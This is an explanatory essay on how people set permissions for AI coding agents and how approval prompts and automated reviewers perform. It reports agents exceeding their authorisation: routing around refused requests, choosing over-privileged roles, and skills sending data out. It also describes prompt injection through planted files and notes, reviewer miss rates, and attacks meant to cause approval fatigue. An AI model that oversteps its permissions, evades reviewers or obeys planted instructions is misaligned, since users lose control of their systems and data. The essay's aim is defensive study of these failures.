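Permission settings are better evidence of what people allow an agent to do than of how closely they watch it. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Many of the rules were very broad. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two nearly equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

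Between about a quarter and a half of users let the agent run almost any code without asking. The range is wide because it is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. A rule this broad applies whatever the stakes, covering both a program that adds up a column of figures and one that empties a database.

62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Some of these sessions may have run in isolated machines, where Anthropic recommends this mode, but the figures don't show how many.

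A broad allow rule can also be part of a careful setup. The settings file for *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, lets Claude Code run shell commands without manual approval. But it also turns on the sandbox, blocks web access and forbids the agent to read folders that usually hold keys and passwords. Counting only allow rules would not distinguish this setup from one that allowed everything.

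Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. With the reviewer on, the software suspends the broadest allow rules, so fewer sessions may now run without any check. The rules apply again if the user switches to another mode.

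### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey answers sound much stricter than the settings data. When an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they check the request more carefully. More than half (56.1%) would never grant an agent administrator access, and 61.7% would never let one have sensitive data. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

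Fewer described themselves as careful when asked about their everyday habits. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said they read none of the code, tested that it worked, and shipped it. Deadlines like that may be most common on a company's most important work.

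Different samples could explain some of the gap between these answers and Anthropic's figures. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and many of them used products other than Claude Code. People with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to reply.

People's answers and their settings can also both be accurate. A programmer may read every deletion request carefully but never see which files a Python program deletes, because a standing rule lets the agent run Python without asking. The same person might refuse administrator access and still let the agent read every file in their own account, including customers' records. In many of the sessions where people bypassed permission checks, they may have done so because the agent was running in an isolated environment.

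Even a careful answer to a permission request may not limit the agent as the user intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several requests during a debugging session. The agent then stopped asking and found another way to continue, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

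### The effect of stakes

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on stakes in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which reports a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

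Those differences are in the expected direction, but they are much smaller than the differences between developers. Wu and colleagues estimate that a developer's general tendency to grant autonomy explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while the average differences between activities explained 2.1%.

Some of the other 70.3% could still reflect sensitivity to stakes. One developer might restrict an agent's tests because they run on live customer data, while another restricts its documentation because doctors rely on it. Both would be responding to stakes, but their choices would partly cancel out in the averages. Activities are also a rough guide to stakes, since testing a pacemaker matters more than testing a game.

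Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approve seven kinds of action without close review. The share who often do so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Developers seem to look harder at requests that mention secrets, but an agent that has already read a secret could leak it through the internet access that they check least.

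In the survey, 65 developers worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. This suggests that high stakes alone don't make people read approval prompts more closely. It doesn't show that these developers' products are less safe, because they may rely on later tests before anything reaches a patient or a factory.

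Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

One reason may be that products make it hard to set limits according to the stakes. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some let users grant permission once for a whole session instead of making many separate decisions, and that permission covers harmful uses as well as harmless ones.

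Users may also worry more about whether the agent has understood them than about whether it will do something risky. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

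On this evidence, people narrow an agent's discretion for a few kinds of action they recognise as dangerous, such as using administrator access. They show little sign of adjusting it to the consequences of the particular action, and they tend to widen it with experience.

### Permissions that agents do not need

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Organisations often fail to follow it even without AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more access than they needed.

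Unused access often goes unnoticed because the people who hold it have no reason to try it. An agent might use it if that looks like a way to finish a task. The same paper cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account before the automated reviewer stopped it.

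Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent, can also lead it to do more than its task requires or allows. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 public skills and found that 6,590, or nearly 10%, took at least one action that a user's task either didn't authorise or didn't need. One skill was supposed to show a graph of the user's recent working sessions, but its instructions also included collecting the computer's network settings and command history and sending them to an outside account.

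The same action can be excessive for one task and necessary for another. When the researchers removed the excess actions entirely from a set of skills, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead allowed each action only for tasks that needed it, agents completed all 249 and still took 89% fewer excess actions.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a way to test for unnecessary permissions one at a time. Their software examines the rule files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. An attacker can plant instructions in such a file, such as an order to upload the project to a stranger's server before starting work. The test has four steps:

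1. A language model lists the permissions that the file requests. The upload needs three: to read the project archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does an ordinary task with all the permissions, in this case renaming a function.
3. The software restores the project, removes one permission and has the agent repeat the task. It does this separately for each permission.
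4. If the renamed function passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task did not need that permission, and the software flags the file.

The software flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 legitimate ones. The test took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per legitimate file. But Shi and colleagues used only one model and one task, renaming a function, which few attacks would help an agent do. A permission that is useless for that task may be essential for another. The results therefore show that the method can find planted requests, but they don't measure how often people give agents too much access.

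The company could run a similar test on its invoice agent by giving it a copy of last month's bills, withdrawing its permission to edit supplier records, and checking whether it still prepares every payment correctly. One month might not be enough, because the agent may need some permissions only for the annual accounts. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If the agent can look up orders in either of two databases, each will seem unnecessary when tested alone, even though the agent needs one of them.

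### Other products and fields

In some products, the makers set the limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that makers often decide whether to require approval based on the task's risk. It also found six business platforms whose agents, once a company has set them up, can run without human involvement, for example whenever an email arrives. In five of the 30 products, users who had sent a request couldn't easily intervene until the agent had finished.

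*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in late May and early June. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. They couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. A person who used both modes would have had very different limits on the agent in each, without having chosen them.

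In scientific computing, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose designers set limits based on the consequences of an agent's actions. An agent can edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because it could otherwise change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. Users can still switch to an "autopilot" level that removes these requests.

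Evidence about personal assistants comes mainly from imagined situations. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to train a futuristic assistant and decide what data it could share. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises the study and reports that its 203 American participants differed widely, and that the same person might share their location for one purpose but not another.

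Yan had people supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and travel plans. According to Salerno and colleagues, those who could set standing rules in advance set most of them to "ask", unlike the many Claude Code users with broad allow rules. But Yan's participants spent only about 15 minutes with the assistant, so they may be more like Claude Code's newest users.

None of these studies links the limits on an agent to the loss each action could cause. A company with an invoice agent could make that link from its own records, which should show the amount of each payment, whether the bank account was new, and who approved it. If the approval software also recorded how long each prompt stayed open and whether the clerk opened the bill, the company could see whether its clerks check a $200,000 payment more carefully than a $20 one.

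## Does asking for approval stop harmful actions?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person who sees it spots the problem and refuses. To measure how often people do this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the command had no effect.

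Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). A check that catches 13.6% of errors has to protect about six and a half times as much money to justify the same cost as one that catches 89%.

Using both checks would hardly have helped. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%.

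The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in August 2026 to explain why the reviewer would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so a programmer who could lose a real database might read more carefully than they did. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but to match the reviewer, people with something at risk would have to be more than six times as likely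 to refuse as the testers were.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The tester experiment is better evidence because everyone should have refused the command.

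Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in real work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

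Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments the most. But the agents received updates that year that may have improved their code, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish carelessness from a reasonable response to better work.

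Approval prompts can also fail when the user isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

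Attackers may learn to exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. A fraudster could send the invoice company forty small, correct-looking bills before the one that matters.

### Harm in real sessions

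Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

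The two groups probably differed in other ways, because users chose their own mode. When Anthropic first described the reviewer, it warned users not to substitute the reviewer for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with the reviewer, perhaps because people left the agent running for longer when they didn't have to answer prompts. At rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, about six manual sessions and seven reviewer sessions would be harmful. The comparison involves real projects, unlike the tester experiment, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer caused the difference.

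### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page or invoice don't reach the reviewer.

The reviewer first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons through the same information and decides again. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

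The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted. The quick stage missed 6.6% of them, but the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

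More context did help the reviewer catch deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to test it. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex handles only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach.

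Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. In tests, human and model attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The researchers also don't expect it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks with unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling a process or deleting old files, with instructions that deliberately leave out part of what the user wants. Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that its reviewer didn't see edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something.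 When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agent often edited a file to get the same effect. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far among those it did see.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code.

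| Who ran the test | Product | Actions to test for misses | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Real overreach by staff members' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Code | Jobs with unclear limits, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | Jobs with unclear limits | 54% | 37% |
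| Yang and colleagues | Codex | Jobs with unclear limits | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | Jobs with unclear limits | 80% | 31% |

The companies' figures differ so much from the outsiders' mainly because the tasks are different. In one of the unclear tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention whose files they are. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

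When the researchers added the missing rule to each request, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer acceptable ones. The agents also behaved better, and none tried an action that went too far in 384 new runs with the rules stated. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key and few users would state their limits so completely. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help.

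Some of the remaining errors come from deliberate design choices. An agent may cancel a job by giving only its number, and a reviewer that can't see what the agent has read can't tell whose job it is. In a separate test with the rules stated, showing reviewers what the agent had read cut their misses on such jobs from 60% to 4%, but it would also expose them to hidden instructions. Codex's reviewer, which judges risk and authorisation separately, blocked all 46 high-risk actions that it considered poorly authorised but approved 16 of 30 such medium-risk actions. This roughly follows OpenAI's policy, which requires clear authorisation only as the risk rises.

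Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the failed attempts. Codex's reviewer had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

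The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through. At that rate, if an agent tried ten unrelated dangerous actions, at least one would get through about 69% of the time. He wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before testing, but the helper is designed to steal data. He doubts that any reviewer could stop this, and a person who saw such an ordinary-looking command would probably approve it too.

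Willison prefers a sandbox because its fixed rules are more predictable than an AI reviewer. A sandbox would limit what the false helper could steal even if everyone had approved the helper.

### Deciding in advance

Users might avoid approval fatigue by making their decisions before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

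One group approved or refused every action. A second group did so only for the 10 actions a model had singled out. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
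| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group alone, but the gap was 25 points among those recruited before that.

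Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them at the time. Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport that the user needed. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing useful, because every action in that category was overreach. But participants couldn't have known this when they set their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

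Postponing decisions doesn't explain why this group approved so much more overreach than people who also decided at the time. Part of the difference may arise because participants who objected strongly to a category could choose "never", which left more permissive participants to answer prompts about it. But even counting actions that were blocked automatically, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Yan's experiment can't identify the reason, but writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

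The group with the model shows another way a prompt can weaken protection. The model had flagged all 7 overreach actions and 3 of the 11 necessary ones. If the software had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overreach action, along with those 3 necessary ones. Because it asked for approval instead, people let 46% of the overreach through.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, though. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreach, but a participant might have been glad to have the $12 travel insurance, and their approval authorised it. Participants also had little reason to refuse, because no real money or messages were involved.

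### What the prompt shows

A better approval prompt can help people notice harm that the action alone doesn't reveal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the person approving it knows how the agent made the file.

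The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
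| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The extra facts accounted for most of the improvement. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Neither arrangement worked well when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. At 33 seconds each, 100 of the better prompts would also take a clerk 55 minutes, and the study can't show whether the clerk would still be reading closely by the end.

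The volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of harmful requests, and Yan's participants who approved every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions. Both rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. People in the two smaller studies made only 12 or 18 decisions, a large share of the requests deserved refusal, and judging them was the whole task. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command while trying to do something else. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to measure how much these differences mattered, but most programmers work in conditions more like those of Anthropic's testers.

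### Where to ask

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which suggests that people are more willing to object to a plan. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes the goal in ordinary language, which the user is well placed to judge. Users probably reject many plans to correct a misunderstanding or express a preference, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because it tested only commands.

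Approving a plan also can't cover everything that happens later. In the auditor example, the user could have approved a good plan before the agent read the supplier's note, so checks partway through a task may also help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The time saved is a reason to check before a mistake affects later steps, but the experiment didn't measure whether people caught more harmful actions.

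For the invoice company, asking the clerk to approve all 400 of a week's bills would probably waste most of the clerk's attention on correct ones. Fixed rules could block payments the company never wants to make, and an automated reviewer could handle most of the rest. The clerk might then see five or ten bills a week, such as those with new bank details. For those, the prompt should show the old and new account numbers side by side and ask the clerk to phone the supplier's known number. The call would give the clerk information that neither the agent nor the reviewer had.

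The company also needs to send each question to someone who can answer it. A clerk who hasn't seen the sales forecasts can't tell whether an order for packing film is too large, even if such prompts are rare. The finance director may be the only person who knows what "pay what we owe" was meant to cover, just as only the user in the file-deletion task knew whose files to delete. Asking the director which bills to include would give the reviewer the missing limit, and the company could then turn the answer into a rule.

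Anthropic's experiment doesn't contradict its advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because the testers weren't engineers examining a change to a system they knew and would have to repair. But the advice works only if reviewers examine the change instead of just clicking to approve it. The clerk's company could check whether the clerk examines bills by occasionally adding false ones to the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers' commands, and counting how often the clerk refuses them.

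## When does narrowing discretion make things worse?

A clerk who refuses every false bill can still cost the company money, such as late fees, by holding up correct ones. A tighter limit on an agent's discretion can also take a decision away from whoever knows most about it, let damage spread while the agent waits for an answer, force a bad result in a case nobody foresaw, or lead the agent to try something riskier.

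### Approvers who are slow or know less

In Punjab, Pakistan, government accountants normally have to approve a purchase before the supplier gets paid. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when procurement officers need less approval. The study, run with the provincial government, covered 600 officers in 26 districts who buy ordinary supplies such as paper and printer toner.

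The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, offered others a bonus for good value, gave a third group both, and changed nothing for the rest. Officers with more autonomy had cash they could spend without prior approval, and the accountants could ask them only for a standard list of documents.

Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. A company that spends $2 million a year on similar goods would save $180,000 if it got the same result.

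Autonomy lowered prices most in districts with obstructive accountants, whom Bandiera and colleagues identified by how many approvals they left until the end of the financial year. The bonus lowered prices only where accountants were prompt, perhaps because an officer who works harder to find a bargain gains little if the approval then takes months. Suppliers also have reason to charge more if they expect to wait for their money. The researchers did not assign the accountants at random, so the slow districts may have differed in other ways.

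VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

Other studies have found that discretion makes purchasing worse, including the Hungarian and Czech studies of contracts just below a threshold. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) studied an Italian reform that gave officials more freedom over municipal building works. Politically connected firms won more contracts, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects were concentrated in lower-quality procurement agencies. Yet *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that discretion over Italian public works made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly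 without worsening the observed results.

The findings differ partly because the officials gained different powers. Officers in Punjab no longer had to wait for an accountant's approval, whereas officials in Hungary and the Czech Republic could decide which firms were allowed to compete. The purchases also differed in how easily they could be checked. An auditor can compare the price of a box of paper with what other offices paid, but no two bridges are alike, so it is harder to prove that an official favoured a friend. Finally, the accountants in Punjab were slow, so removing their approval removed a source of delay as well as a safeguard.

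The company's clerk could become a slow accountant too. If the clerk's manager notices a $6,000 payment to a fraudster but never notices forty late fees of $200, the clerk has a good reason to hold any unusual payment, even though the late fees total $8,000.

The Punjab experiment is mostly about delay and obstruction. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) shows more directly what happens when a rule overrides a regulator's knowledge. In this experiment in India, an environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspection at some factories but had to choose the extra inspections at random. Compliance barely improved, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. The researchers estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

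People also overrate their own knowledge. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants but let managers overrule it. The more often managers overruled the test, the worse their hires were on average. The firms could learn this because they had recorded each exception and how long each new employee stayed. A company that lets its AI agent depart from a rule should likewise record each exception and its outcome, since otherwise it can't tell whether the agent's exceptions improve on the rule.

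### Harm that grows during the wait

Suppose the company also has an AI agent watch the computers in its warehouse, which packs orders day and night. At 3 a.m. one computer starts encrypting its own files. This could be a harmless backup or ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. The agent can disconnect the whole warehouse, which would stop an attack at once. But this would also halt packing, costing $50 a minute, until a manager answers the phone and lifts the block.

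If the attack is real, the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes, and each one costs $1,000 to restore. Packing will have to stop in any case. The manager can tell an attack from a backup, so the only question is whether the agent should act before the manager answers.

Let p be the chance that the attack is real, W the extra damage from waiting if it is, and F the damage from a false alarm. The agent should act without waiting if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, if p is greater than F/(W + F).

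| Time until the manager answers | Extra computers infected | W | F | Act first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
| 20 minutes | 3 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 25% |
| 40 minutes | 15 | $15,000 | $2,000 | 12% |
| 60 minutes | 63 | $63,000 | $3,000 | 5% |

The agent needs less certainty to act when the wait is longer, because the damage from the attack keeps doubling while the harm from a false alarm grows at a constant rate. If the attack infected only one more computer every ten minutes, the required certainty would stay at 33% however long the wait.

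Higher stakes lower the threshold here. If each computer cost $2,000 to restore, the agent with a 40-minute wait should act when p is above about 6%. But if the cost of halting the warehouse also doubled, the threshold would go back to 12%. As in Holmström's model, multiplying the losses from both kinds of mistake by the same number doesn't change the result.

The calculation also depends on how often alarms are real. If the agent gets 200 such alarms a year and only one is an attack, p is 0.5%, and disconnecting the warehouse every time would waste about $398,000 to save $15,000. The company could instead let the agent disconnect only the suspicious computer. Suppose this also stops the attack and costs $1 a minute. A false alarm then costs $40 over a 40-minute wait, so the agent can act on much weaker evidence and should do so whenever p is above about 0.3%.

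### Containing harm and repairing it

Disconnecting a computer under attack contains the harm, and a person can reverse it in a minute. Wiping the computer might also stop the attack, but it could destroy files that have no copy. Breaking into the attacker's server could damage a stranger's machine that the attacker had taken over. The case for acting first is much weaker for wiping or breaking in, even though they respond to the same emergency.

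A failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows why the difference between stopping a system and repairing it matters when people are in a hurry. On 1 August 2012, faulty software placed millions of unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff trying to repair the fault made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. They had to understand the fault to repair it, but they could have stopped all automated orders without knowing what was wrong.

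An action meant to protect computers can still be hard to reverse. The security company CrowdStrike sends updates to its customers' computers quickly because attackers move quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them by hand.

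Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the company's classifiers, which can contain harm without asking a person first. It checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and then alerts a person. If the alarm is false, the company loses one test run.

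Attackers can also exploit this kind of freedom. A competitor who learns that the agent disconnects any computer that behaves oddly could set off false alarms every night. An exception for emergencies can also come to cover ordinary work, as US forces found with self-defence. The company should therefore limit how many computers the agent can disconnect in one night and require it to tell a person each time it disconnects one.

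### Cases the rule-maker did not foresee

The company might forbid its agent to pay any bill without a delivery note. This rule would usually be sensible, but if a fire destroyed the office where the notes are kept, the agent would stop paying 300 honest suppliers.

Lawyers have long debated when to use a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and when to use a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argues that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court does it for a standard afterwards, so drivers have to predict what the court will decide.

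A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time someone applies it. Suppose it takes $600 of a manager's time to write a good rule for a type of bill, and $5 of a clerk's time to judge one such bill without a rule. The rule is worth writing if the company expects more than 120 of these bills. That makes a rule worthwhile for courier bills, which arrive every day, but probably not for bills from the week of a fire.

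An AI agent changes this calculation because it can apply a standard very cheaply. At 5 cents a bill, the rule would need to cover 12,000 bills to save the same amount. But Kaplow also considers the harm of not knowing in advance how a standard will apply. A finance director who tells the agent to pay "whatever is reasonable" may not find out what the agent considers reasonable until after it has paid.

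Kaplow warns against comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard, since a rule can contain many exceptions and a judge can apply a standard crudely. The company could have written an exception for missing delivery notes if it had thought of one. Rules do worst in cases nobody anticipated. In 1958, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, and Lon Fuller asked whether it would forbid a war memorial made from a working military truck.

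Even ordinary work depends on people bending rules. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers sometimes protest by obeying every traffic regulation, which brings the centre of the city to a halt.

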